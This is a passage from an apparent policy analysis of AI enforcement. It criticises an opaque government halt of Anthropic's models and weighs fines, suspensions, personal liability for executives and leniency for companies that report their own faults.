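The episode is a poor model for how to decide on a halt. The government published neither its criteria nor its reasons, so outsiders could not tell how the next developer might avoid the same treatment. The terms for lifting the controls were also private, apart from a letter in which the Commerce Secretary described Anthropic's undertakings. The company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, while Mythos 5 remained limited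 to approved American organisations. These terms look like licence conditions, but the government negotiated them while it had Anthropic's main product switched off.

The government's motives were also open to question, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March and the resulting lawsuit was still under way. The decision may have been unrelated to that dispute, but the government published no reasons, so nobody could check. The Atlantic Council recommends legislation so that the next halt follows a clear and public process.

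### Fines, suspensions and personal liability

A suspension stops the dangerous activity, while a fine lets it continue and relies on the company to change its behaviour. A suspension can also cost the company more. If the two suspended models had brought in a fifth of Anthropic's revenue (an invented share), 19 days offline would have cost about $677 million at the July run rate, compared with $380 million for 19 days of the Kill Switch Act's highest fine.

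A suspension also harms customers who did nothing wrong, so a regulator may hesitate to impose one for a modest breach. Fines are useful for breaches that the company has already corrected, such as a late report or a missed drill. When a safeguard is still broken, stopping the affected work should come first. Some proposals use both sanctions. The testing bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would add daily fines to its condition on release, according to Biometric Update.

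Neither sanction necessarily affects the person who made the decision. Shareholders pay a company's fine, while the executive who cancelled the safety tests may keep a bonus for finishing on time. In Britain, a court can convict a director if the company broke the law and the director agreed to the offence, knowingly let it happen, or caused it by neglect. Higher courts can impose unlimited fines, and some offences carry imprisonment. ONR can also ask a court to disqualify the director from running companies. The Kill Switch Act's fines would apply only to the company.

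Personal liability could be a strong deterrent at a developer whose ordinary fines would be small relative to its revenue. But it could also make staff hide mistakes, or encourage a company to blame a junior engineer for a fault that its managers had refused to fix. ONR tells inspectors to consider the whole management chain, and to weigh the employer's actions before prosecuting an employee. An AI law could go further by limiting personal liability to senior managers who knew that a required safeguard was missing and kept the work going, or who deceived the regulator.

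Leniency for self-reporting helps uncover faults that inspectors miss. The Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine, but it does not guarantee any particular reduction. A company deciding whether to report a fault must compare a certain, reduced fine with the chance of a full one. For reporting to be cheaper, the reduction must be more than 80% if inspectors have a 20% chance of finding the fault, or more than 40% if they have a 60% chance.

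A regulator with few inspectors would therefore have to waive almost the whole fine to get companies to report hidden faults. The NRC sometimes waives the entire fine for a plant that finds its own violation and corrects it promptly. A company that reports a fault should still have to stop the affected work until the repair is finished, and it should lose the discount if it knew about the fault and kept operating.
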